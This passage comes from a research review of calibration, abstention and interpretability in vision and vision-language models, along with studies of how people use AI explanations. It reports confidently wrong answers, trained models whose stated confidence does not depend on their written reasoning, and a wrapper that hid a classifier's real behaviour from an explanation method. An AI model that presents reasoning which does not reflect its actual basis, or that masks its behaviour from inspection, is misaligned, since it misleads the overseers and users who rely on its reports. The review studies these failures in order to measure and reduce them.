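| FUSE | Probabilities and internals | 50 runs, plus embeddings | 500 |
| HARMONY | Probabilities and internals | One run of a small network | Thousands |

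For a closed model that returns only text, Visual Semantic Entropy is the best-supported method when the photo may be ambiguous, but asking the model to state its confidence takes less computation. A developer who runs an open model and has thousands of checked answers should try a predictor like HARMONY. Even with methods that need no labels, a developer needs some checked answers to choose a sensible threshold for abstention.

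### Whether larger models state their confidence better

Ferdous leaves open whether stated confidence improves in larger models. The clearest sign that it does comes from a text benchmark, *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which gave 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions. It scored them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the correct answers. Two models beat the human tester. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models weren't always better calibrated, and several scored worse than they would have by giving every option equal probability.

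Confident mistakes remain common in harder text tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents from six labs, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on finding answers in documents. Of 167 wrong answers, 72% had a stated confidence of 80 or above out of 100, and only 9% had one below 50.

Results on images are worse. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), four models judged whether pictures offered as legal evidence were real or synthetic, and all of them were less accurate when they stated higher confidence. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 but only 29% at level 7, which it chose far more often. Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 66% to 21%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 72% to 55%. Spotting synthetic images is an unusual task, so these figures may not carry over to naming birds, but they show that even a recent, capable model can be less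 accurate when it states higher confidence.

### Training a model to state its confidence honestly

*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that receive a higher reward. Part of the reward is a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. For a question the model gets right 70% of the time, always saying 0.9 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, while always saying 0.7 gives 0.21, the lowest possible. The model therefore receives the most reward by stating its true chance of being right.

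The model also outputs separate confidence scores for visual perception and reasoning. The combined score is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower score than an ordinary average would be. If the model gives 0.3 for detecting the streaks on the sparrow's chest and 0.9 for inferring the species from them, the combined score is 2 × 0.3 × 0.9/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.60.

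No dataset records whether a model saw an image correctly, so Xiao and colleagues instead hide 80% of the image and measure how much the probabilities of the words in the model's description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image. Visual confidence should be high when the change is large and the model's word choices were also certain.

Across 13 sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and logic, this training reduced the average ECE from 0.421 to 0.098 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and from 0.401 to 0.071 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.76 for the smaller model and from 0.55 to 0.76 for the larger one. The models also answered more questions correctly.

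Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, then tested whether the trained models' confidence depends on their written reasoning. They replaced the model's description of the image with a different one and checked whether the stated confidence changed. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it stayed nearly the same in about 40% of cases before training and 82–90% afterwards. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that share rose much less, from 64–73% to 70–79%. The trained models' confidence rose slightly on average when the researchers hid all the reasoning from them, and it didn't systematically fall after phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck".

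Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of each difficulty, without checking each answer. That may be part of the explanation, but the higher AUROC shows that the stated confidence also helps separate right answers from wrong ones within a set of questions. A model could estimate its chance of being right directly from the image and question. A developer can therefore use the trained confidence to flag doubtful answers, but shouldn't present the written reasoning as the basis for that confidence.

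Other training methods tie confidence to the image more directly. In *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026) show the model a clean and a corrupted version of each image, and penalise it unless its confidence is lower for the corrupted one. They also compare several answers to the same question and require higher confidence for the better ones. Neither comparison requires labels for how confident the model should be.

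### Declining to answer

Some questions can't be answered from the image, and a model should say so. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a test of 2,079 questions and made about half of them unanswerable, for example by masking part of the image or adding contradictory information. The table shows the percentage results for the science and engineering questions. The firm instruction told the models that wrong answers would have consequences.

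| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, normal prompt | Declined when also asked for confidence | Declined with firm instruction and confidence | Accuracy on answerable questions, normal prompt → firm instruction and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 | 26.6 | 56.7 | 60.7 → 56.7 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 68.3 → 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.0 | 8.3 | 22.5 | 50.0 → 46.7 |

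By default, these 2025 models almost never declined to answer, though later ones may do better. Asking for a confidence score made Claude and GPT-5 decline much more often, which suggests that they could sometimes detect that evidence was missing but didn't act on it unprompted. Adding a second copy of the model to check each answer raised Claude's rate to as much as 92%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell to 39%. No system exceeded 65% on both measures. The models did best when the evidence was missing altogether. When it was degraded or contradictory, they tended to work out an answer anyway.

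Letting a model decline to answer works well on ordinary photos. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, asked models to sort noisy photos into ten everyday categories, then added one line allowing the answer "unknown" for ambiguous images. The models declined more often as the noise increased and were much more accurate on the photos they still classified.

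The same approach failed where the models lacked specialist knowledge. On photos of galaxies that human volunteers had found hard to classify, the option to decline barely improved accuracy. When the models had to separate real heart recordings from random lines, GPT-4o-mini rejected every set of random lines, but 64% of what it rejected was real recordings.

Wang and Nalisnick found a way to predict such failures without labels. They had a model write 20 captions for an image and measured how much the captions differed. Captions varied more for noisy everyday photos, and the models were more likely to decline those photos. But captions for ambiguous galaxies were as uniform as captions for clear ones. A model that hasn't learned that streak width separates two sparrows could fail in the same way, by describing the blurred chest consistently with no sign that the blur matters.

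A refusal doesn't prove that the model noticed the missing evidence. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on questions that their images couldn't answer. An instruction to refuse if the image lacked evidence raised the refusal rate by 19 to 45 percentage points. A vague instruction to refuse anything that "should not be answered" raised it by 18 to 41 points, although it didn't mention the image. The effect also depended on where the instruction appeared. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the instruction about evidence added 45 points after the question but only 30 before it, while the two InternVL3 models refused more often when the instruction came first.

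Further training raised refusal rates more than changing the model's internal activations did, but some of the trained models' replies combined a refusal with an attempt to answer. To change the activations, Suresh and colleagues took the difference between a model's average activations on questions it had refused and on questions it had answered. Pushing the activations in that direction made refusals somewhat more frequent under different instructions, and they found no sign that the model began refusing requests it could fulfil, such as describing a picture.

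## Whether interpretability makes a vision model more reliable

Interpretability could make a vision model more reliable in two ways. Developers might use explanations to find and repair faults before anyone relies on the model, or users might use the explanation of a single answer to judge whether to believe it. The evidence is fairly good for repair and much weaker for judging single answers. One family of interpretable networks was also less robust than ordinary networks.

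### X-ray models that relied on the wrong marks

In 2020, several research groups published models that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models in the same way to find out what such models had learned. Like the published models, theirs learned from negative and positive images from different sources. The 112,120 negative X-rays came from one US hospital, and the 408 positive ones from scientific papers and websites. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

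The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler networks did no better. The gap also remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so patients without visible signs didn't explain it.

This test showed that the models had a fault but not what it was. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the edges of the image and the markers that label the left or right side of the body, which suggested that the models relied on these features. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by editing the images. Putting a marker typical of positive images into a negative one raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.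 Moving the shoulders to the top border also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the models used a difference in how the two sources positioned patients.

Testing at another hospital would not have revealed every shortcut. The difference in positioning also existed in the Spanish data, so a model could rely on it and still score well there. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of disease. The researchers used explanations to help find a fault that an outside test alone could have missed, but they needed the edited images to confirm it.

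Heat maps are less useful for detecting shortcuts that have no particular location. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that a model can use an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings. These properties affect the whole image, including the lungs. A heat map that highlights only the lungs could therefore look reassuring even if the model is responding to the type of machine.

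### Training a model to ignore the background

Once developers know that a model relies on the wrong region, they can penalise this during training. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli, 2024) introduces a method for this called ISNet. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which makes a heat map by passing the output score back through the network and dividing it among the inputs at each layer. ISNet trains the network to reduce both classification errors and the total relevance, positive or negative, that the map assigns to the background. This requires a mask for each training image that separates the object from the background. The finished model needs neither masks nor heat maps, so it runs as fast as the same network trained without ISNet.

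To test the method, Bassi and colleagues added a circle, square or triangle to the background of each training image so that the shape predicted the label. They tested the models on images with the same shapes, with no shapes, and with shapes that pointed to the wrong label. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and account for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Task | Model | Same shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
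|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Dog breeds | ISNet | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Ordinary | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | ISNet | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Facial features | Ordinary | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Facial features | ISNet | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

An ordinary dog classifier trained on photos without added shapes scored 0.56. ISNet's 0.55 is therefore close to what this type of network can do with these dogs, and the ordinary model's 0.93 came largely from the shapes. Bassi and colleagues also report that ISNet did significantly better than all the models they compared it with on COVID-19 and tuberculosis X-rays from outside sources.

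The results depend heavily on the kind of heat map used in training. An earlier method that penalises the background in Grad-CAM maps scored 0.94 on dogs with the familiar shapes but only 0.10 on dogs with misleading ones. Another, which uses plain gradients, scored 0.85 and 0.30. Training against a heat map that misses part of what the network uses may improve the map without removing the shortcut.

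Researchers are still developing this approach. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026) also trains on heat maps, to make predictions depend less on what surrounds the chest in the image. Other methods use experts' behaviour. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) describes a network that takes in both the X-ray and records of where radiologists looked.

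Developers can also penalise a model for relying on badly detected concepts. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez give each concept in a bottleneck model a weight that rises if its detector is often wrong on held-out images or if several detectors disagree about the current image. Training then penalises the predictor for being sensitive to concepts with high weights. In their test with coloured shapes, adding this penalty to training on several predictors raised accuracy after an encoder swap only from 48.6% to 50.5%. On birds, the penalty lowered ordinary accuracy from 71.4% to 69.2%.

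### Choosing concepts the model can detect

A concept bottleneck model normally uses every concept on its list, including those the photo doesn't show clearly. Information pursuit checks one concept at a time instead. At each step it picks the concept expected to be most informative about the diagnosis, given the answers so far, and it stops when another answer would add little. The concepts it checked form the explanation.

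The original method treats every answer as correct. If a scan for bowel cancer doesn't show the lymph nodes, the concept detector still gives a yes or no about whether they look abnormal. Nahiduzzaman, Korevaar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis*, therefore estimate how uncertain each answer is, using dropout sampling. If $S$ runs of the detector give a concept the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_S$, with average $\bar{p}$, the uncertainty is

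$$u = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s p_s(1-p_s) + \frac{1}{S}\sum_s (p_s - \bar{p})^2$$

The first term measures the doubt within each run, and the second measures how much the runs disagree. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the terms are 0.143 and 0.107, which add up to 0.25. Three runs that all give 0.5 also score 0.25, because the sum always equals $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$ and so depends only on the average probability. The sum can show that the model is unsure about the streaks on a bird's chest, but not whether the cause is blur or a lack of training photos.

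The score still helps find wrong concept answers. Its AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was between 0.80 and 0.96 on five medical image datasets.

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues used the uncertainties in two ways. One variant ignores any answer whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The other passes the uncertainties to the network that picks the next concept, and training penalises that network for picking concepts with wrong answers. The second variant worked better in their tests. The first version of the paper, from 2025, reported about 3.2% higher AUC (area under the curve) for the diagnosis and explanations about 20% shorter than the baseline. The 2026 version reports about 5% higher accuracy than the original method, again with 20% fewer concepts. On one set of skin images, the method used an average of 23 of the 38 concepts.

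### Right diagnoses based on wrong concepts

A shorter list can still contain mistakes, even when the model's confidence scores are good. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez argued in 2026, without measuring calibration, that a model can be well calibrated on its final labels while detecting concepts wrongly. This calibration is measured only on the labels, so it can be perfect even if every "striped chest" score is wrong.

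Two papers from Nahiduzzaman's group provide some evidence on whether interpretability makes a vision model more reliable. In the 2026 paper on uncertainty-aware pursuit, the second version of the method had an expected calibration error of only 0.055 on breast ultrasound. In *ReCAP*, Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026) then tested the same method on the same dataset and found that only 43% of its explanations were free of wrong concepts. This comparison is approximate because the models were trained separately for each paper.

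*ReCAP* also introduces a method of that name designed to produce fewer such explanations. The table gives averages over five medical datasets.

| Method | Diagnoses right | Explanations with no wrong concept | Right diagnoses with a wrong concept | Concepts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information pursuit | 83.8% | 65.4% | 27.1% | 4.7 |
| Ignoring uncertain answers | 84.2% | 64.0% | 30.4% | 5.5 |
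| Choosing by uncertainty | 84.6% | 57.8% | 33.0% | 6.0 |
| ReCAP | 85.8% | 84.7% | 9.6% | 2.0 |

Both uncertainty-aware versions gave less reliable explanations than the older form of information pursuit, which doesn't use uncertainty, although the share of correct diagnoses hardly differed. Explanations from standard concept bottleneck models were even less reliable. About half of them contained an error, even when the researchers counted only the few concepts with the largest weights.

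In ReCAP, the concept detector can abstain on any concept whose uncertainty is too high, and the method treats "no answer" as a possible result when it chooses what to check next. It picks the concept with the lowest score

$$s = \sum_a p(a)^3\, G(a), \qquad G(a) = 1 - \sum_y p(y \mid a)^2$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of each possible result (yes, no or no answer), and $G(a)$ measures how uncertain the diagnosis would still be afterwards. Suppose two diagnoses are equally likely. A concept with a 50% chance of yes, where either answer would settle the diagnosis, scores 0. A concept on which the detector is certain to abstain leaves the diagnosis at 50–50 and scores $1^3 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, so ReCAP avoids it.

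The cubes also improve a concept's score when its two answers are equally likely, even if it reveals nothing about the diagnosis. An uninformative concept with a 50% chance of yes scores $2 \times 0.5^3 \times 0.5 = 0.125$, much better than 0.5. In simulations, this preference for even splits helped when two findings were informative only in combination, but did harm when such combinations mattered little or not at all.

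After reaching a diagnosis, ReCAP removes concepts that make almost no difference to it. For knee X-rays, this shortened the average explanation from 5.4 concepts to 2.9 and raised the share of explanations without a wrong concept from 88.3% to 90.4%.

Much of ReCAP's improvement probably comes from giving shorter explanations. With information pursuit, 27.1% of correct diagnoses had at least one wrong concept, out of an average of 4.7. If errors were independent, each concept would be right about 93.5% of the time, so using two concepts would reduce that share to about 13%. ReCAP's actual figure is 9.6%, and better choice of concepts seems to explain the rest of the improvement. On images of blood cells, more than 90% of ReCAP's explanations were free of errors at every length from two to ten concepts, while the other methods generally got worse as the explanations grew.

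ReCAP is also mathematically guaranteed to choose concepts that achieve at least 63% of the best possible value on its own measure of how well they separate the diagnoses. The guarantee assumes a fixed number of concepts and exact probability estimates. It doesn't ensure that any concept is right, and Nahiduzzaman and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations with clinicians.

### Declining to answer, or asking a person

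Doubt about concepts can also help a system decide when to decline an answer. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, learn a checklist for each class, with a 1 for every concept that should be present and a 0 for the others. The distance between a photo and a class is the sum of the differences between the photo's concept scores and the checklist. An invented example for the fence-post bird shows the calculation:

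| Concept | Score | Song sparrow checklist | Difference | Lincoln's sparrow checklist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad streaks | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Dark chest spot | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Buff chest | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Distance | | | 1.2 | | 1.8 |

Conformal prediction sets a threshold, and the system returns every species whose distance is within it. A threshold of 2 gives both sparrows, 1.5 gives only the song sparrow, and 1 gives an empty set, so the system rejects the photo. The table also shows which concepts contribute most to the doubt. The chest spot adds the most to the song sparrow's distance, so a person could look there first.

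On the CUB bird photos, the method rejected 53.3% of the images by returning an empty set, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary logistic regression on the same concept scores. When it did answer, the set contained the right species 95.0% of the time, compared with 92.1% for logistic regression. Zhang and colleagues treat this as useful caution, but the empty sets also show that the conformal guarantee failed. The sets were meant to contain the right species for 95% of all photos, including the rejected ones. They did so for only about 44%, and those from logistic regression for about 65%. A likely reason is that the calibration photos weren't similar enough to the test photos, since Zhang and colleagues note that accuracy on CUB was much lower in testing than in training.

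Disagreement between models is another sign of uncertainty. In an example from Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, five separately trained detectors scored the same photo 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 for "grey legs". The bird was a groove-billed ani, but the model classified it as a shiny cowbird, another dark species. A person who looked at the legs might have corrected the mistake.

*Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that asks for this kind of help. It uses ten concept bottleneck models, trained together to be accurate and to give different concept scores. The models share most of their parameters, which saves memory. When they disagree too much about a photo, the system asks an expert whether a particular concept is present, then gives more weight to the models that match the expert's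 answer. It repeats this until the models agree enough or it reaches its question limit.

Feng and colleagues tested the system on photos of beavers and on images of one kind of skin growth. Compared with a system that measures the uncertainty of a single model, it answered more cases on its own, asked fewer questions and was more accurate on the cases it answered. This is encouraging for settings where an expert is available, but the test covered only two classes.

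### Catching a matching model's errors with concepts

Matching models such as CLIP have no concept layer, but they can score an image against descriptions of concepts. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, use this to detect errors. Their method, ORCA, works in four steps:

1. A language model suggests concepts for each class, and the researchers keep the same number, $K$, for every class.
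2. CLIP scores the image against the concepts of all the classes.
3. ORCA ranks all the scores together and keeps the top $K$.
4. The class with the largest share of these concepts is the answer, and its share is the confidence.

A second version gives higher-ranked concepts more weight. For $K = 3$, the weights are 0.44, 0.35 and 0.22. Suppose the first and third concepts belong to the song sparrow and the second to Lincoln's sparrow. The simple version gives a confidence of 0.67 for song sparrow, and the weighted version gives 0.65. If the song sparrow's concepts were first and second, the weighted version would give 0.78, while the simple one would still give 0.67.

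The concepts can also suggest why an answer is wrong. In one example, a photo of a ship also showed a road, and CLIP confidently labelled the ship a car. The strongest concepts included "road vehicle" and "four wheels" for cars, and "cargo area" and "trailer" for trucks. This mixture lowered ORCA's confidence and suggested the road as a likely cause of the error.

ORCA's gains in finding errors are modest. With one CLIP model on ImageNet, the weighted version raised the AUROC from 79.4 for the top probability to 80.9. Averaging the concept scores for each class gave 80.8, so the ranking added almost nothing by this measure. Nguyen and colleagues also measured the share of wrong answers that got through when the threshold accepted 95% of right ones. The simple version reduced this share from 72.9% to 69.2% on ImageNet, and the weighted version reduced it from 80.2% to 71.3% on satellite images,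 so most errors would still reach the user. ViLU did much better on ImageNet in its own tests, but it needs labelled examples and gives no reasons.

### Readable and ordinary networks compared

These methods add explanations or checks to a model, but a more direct question is whether readable networks are more reliable to begin with. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured 326 image classifiers on nine qualities. It compared twelve B-cos networks, which are designed so that their heat maps add up exactly to the output, with the corresponding standard networks.

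| Quality | Standard | B-cos |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Robustness to deliberate attacks | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Robustness to corrupted images | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Robustness to other kinds of image, such as sketches | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0033 | 0.0115 |
| Balance between classes | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Focus on the object, not the background | 0.93 | 0.90 |
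| Use of shape over texture | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Parameters, in millions | 37 | 36 |

The robustness scores are shares of each network's ordinary accuracy. A score of 0.26 means that B-cos networks classified roughly 20% of corrupted images correctly, compared with about 45% for standard networks. The B-cos networks' calibration error was about three and a half times that of standard networks. This error measure combines two others, so it isn't directly comparable with the ECE figures elsewhere. The differences in accuracy and class balance are weak evidence, because neither is statistically significant at the 5% level.

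Hesse and colleagues suggest that B-cos networks may lose robustness because their weights have to align with the input, which limits what they can represent. The training method could also play a part. In another comparison, networks trained with a newer set of methods scored 0.04 to 0.06 for robustness to corrupted images, while standard versions scored 0.50. Because training can have such a large effect, twelve pairs of networks aren't enough to show how much of the B-cos result comes from the design. The study also has no group of concept bottleneck models, so its result doesn't apply to readable models in general. It does show that developers can't assume exact heat maps make a B-cos network more robust.

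Hesse and colleagues left explainability out of the nine qualities because measuring it requires a particular explanation method, and the suitable method may differ from one network to another. The study therefore can't show whether networks with better explanations tend to be more reliable, only how one interpretable design performs.

Other changes made models more reliable without making them easier to interpret. Hesse and colleagues compared 25 ordinary networks with versions trained first on unlabelled images and then on labelled ones. These versions were more accurate (0.84 against 0.81) and more robust to other kinds of image (0.73 against 0.58).

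### Explanations that change or mislead

Retraining a model can change its explanations while leaving its accuracy almost the same. Feng and colleagues listed the ten most important concepts for each of several bird models that differed mainly in their random starting weights. The combined list had 51 concepts, compared with the ten it would have had if all the models had relied on the same ones. They also trained models to differ from one another. One of these identified beavers partly by their teeth and small size, while another relied mostly on the absence of features such as stripes.

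Each of these explanations could be faithful to its own model, but it is a mistake to treat any one of them as the reason that the animal is a beaver, since an equally accurate model would give another. A company could also train many models and publish the one with the most respectable explanations. Feng and colleagues recommend fixing the selection criteria in advance and reporting on all the models. Having several equally accurate models can also help developers choose a fairer one. In a test on photos of faces, ten models were about equally accurate, but the gap in how well they worked for two groups ranged from 0.001 to 0.059.

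A clear visual explanation can still mislead. Some networks that learn without labels produce attention maps that closely outline the objects in a photo. Yet when Hesse and colleagues tested models of this type with only the last layer trained on labels, the models relied more on the background than ordinary networks did, scoring 0.88 for object focus against 0.93. Explanations can also be deliberately manipulated, as with the wrapper that hid a classifier's real behaviour from LIME.

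Developers can deal with these problems more easily than users can. A developer can compare explanations across thousands of images and several models, then edit the images to test a suspicion, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. One misleading heat map wastes some of the developer's time. A patient or birdwatcher has one image and one explanation, and usually can't run the model again on an edited copy. They can only compare the explanation with what they see. They can check "striped chest" this way if the chest is in focus, but not a highlighted patch with no stated reason. For a single answer, a confidence score or a rule for declining doubtful cases is more useful than an explanation, provided the developer has tested it on similar images.

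## What non-experts do with explanations of image decisions

People over-rely on a model when they accept a wrong answer, and under-rely on it when they reject a right one. A good explanation should reduce both errors, which requires people to accept right answers more readily than wrong ones.

Overall accuracy can hide whether this happens. Suppose a bird app chooses between two sparrows and identifies 80% of photos correctly. A user accepts 70% of its answers at random and picks the other species for the rest, so the user is right 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. If an explanation makes the user accept 90% of answers, still at random, that figure rises to 74%. The user is right more often but no better at spotting mistakes, and now accepts 90% of the wrong answers. A study therefore has to report separately what people did when the model was right and when it was wrong.

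### Three ways to test people

Researchers can test an explanation by asking people to rate it, as the volunteers did with FaCT's concepts, or to predict the model's output. They can also ask people to judge whether the model is right, often by having them give their own answer after seeing the model's.

Predicting a model's answer and judging whether that answer is right are different skills. Someone who has noticed that a model labels a bird "song sparrow" whenever there are reeds in the image can predict its answers without knowing anything about sparrows. Recognizing a wrong label takes knowledge of birds, so an experienced birder can do it even with no understanding of how the model works.

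### Good ratings without understanding

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people could predict an AI's answers on a task where knowledge of the subject couldn't help. The researchers showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether a short stretch of the line held a particular peak or valley. Random bumps of similar size made that stretch hard to find, so a coloured band marked it. The band covered the right stretch exactly for some participants, but for others the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

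| Share of the band in the right place | Average accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The gap between the top two groups was too uncertain to count as real, but accuracy clearly fell at 70%. Even with a perfectly placed band, many people stayed close to guessing.

Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their ability to predict the AI only in the group with fully correct bands. Users of a real model can't know how faithful its explanations are, so their ratings are weak evidence that they understand it. Some people who predicted well described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI was looking for, so someone can predict the AI well without understanding its rule.

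The level at which accuracy falls may be different for images than for wavy lines. Baer and colleagues cite work on image models by Colin and colleagues, who found no clear link between how faithful heat maps were in automatic tests and how well people predicted the model's answers.

Geng and colleagues tested VisionLogic with Colin's method. Participants studied photos with the model's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers for new photos without any explanation. For a model that distinguished huskies from wolves, people trained with VisionLogic averaged 85% correct over three sessions, compared with 68% for people who had seen only the photos and answers. Two older concept methods averaged 69% and 61%, so neither clearly helped. For two kinds of fox, none of the methods improved on showing only the photos and answers. In a study that only compares explanations with one another,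 the best one may appear useful even if it adds nothing.

### Heat maps and prototypes in HIVE

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), an influential early comparison, ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each. It tested Grad-CAM heat maps, ProtoPNet, BagNet and ProtoTree. BagNet builds its heat map by scoring small regions separately and adding up the scores, and ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

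In one task, participants saw a bird photo with a prediction and its explanation, and said whether they thought the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the answer they thought was right. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to use the explanations.

| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right answer picked from four, model right | Right answer picked from four, model wrong |
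|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Seeing four Grad-CAM maps together helped when the model was right, but when it was wrong, participants did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. They may have picked the most convincing map, which would often be the one for the model's answer.

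Participants also rated their understanding of the method on a five-point scale. The average was 3.8 after the task and fell to 3.5 once they saw how they had scored. Several wrote that they had expected to do better.

Kim and colleagues concluded that explanations lead people to believe wrong predictions. Their design can't fully establish this, because no group judged the predictions without explanations, and such a group might have believed just as many wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that HIVE didn't show participants how strongly each prototype matched the photo, although the models use this to decide. It also objects that people differ widely when they put precise numbers on vague qualities such as similarity.

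### Concepts that people can check and change

Two experiments that Bogani and colleagues published in September 2026 do include a group without help. In one, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people told Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows after seeing three example photos of each. Each of the 705 participants classified ten items with one of four levels of support:

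- **No support:** the participant saw only the email or photo.
- **Label only:** the participant also saw the model's answer.
- **Fixed concepts:** the display added six concepts, such as "striped chest" or "time pressure", and showed which ones the model had detected.
- **Editable concepts:** the participant could also switch any concept on or off and see whether the model's answer changed.

Bogani and colleagues chose the items so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. They warned participants who had AI support that it could make mistakes, but never told them whether their own answers were right. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

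| Items | No support | Label only | Fixed concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| All sparrows | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |
| Sparrows the model got right | 74 | 85 | 90 | 89 |

In the email task, people did better with any of the three kinds of AI support than with none, and the three didn't differ significantly overall. But on the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts got about 68% right, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. People without the AI did about as well on these emails as those with fixed concepts, so the concepts seem to have cancelled out the harm done by the wrong label.

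In the sparrow task, people with either kind of concept did significantly better than people without support, while people with labels alone did not. But the two concept groups, at 82% and 83%, weren't significantly better than the label-only group, and they were only slightly above the 80% that someone would get by accepting every answer from the model.

Most of the gain on sparrows came from following the model when it was right. The averages in the table imply that people without support were right about roughly 70% of the sparrows that the model got wrong, compared with 60% for people with editable concepts and 50–55% for people with labels or fixed concepts. These differences weren't statistically significant, but they give no sign that fixed concepts helped people resist the model's mistakes about birds.

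Participants who used the editing feature did better. Of the 86 who could edit the sparrow concepts, 56 did so at least once, and they were right 86% of the time overall and 65% of the time when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was higher than the label-only group's, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). They may have been more careful people to begin with. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it fully explains the result, since excluding non-editors made no comparable difference in the email task. That argument is only partly convincing, because care may matter more when judging an unfamiliar bird than an email.

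People mostly edited in the right places. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had detected wrongly and only 5% of those it had right. They classified 88% of the photos correctly when they changed at least one concept, compared with 79% when they changed none. In the email task, where a concept like "operational tone" is harder to judge, editing made little difference (82% against 83%).

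The sparrow task was unusually favourable to editing. Bogani and colleagues used only photos in which every relevant body part was visible, which would have excluded the fence-post bird with its blurred chest. They also chose six features that completely separate the two species in the dataset's labels, so a fully corrected list should always lead to the right answer.

Bogani and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that concepts are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, when the concepts are concrete and easy to see, and when people interact with them. This is plausible, but the experiments differed in too many ways to test each condition separately. The email results also partly contradict this conclusion, because fixed concepts protected people from wrong answers even though the task was familiar and the concepts were vaguer. This may be because people could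 judge an email for themselves.

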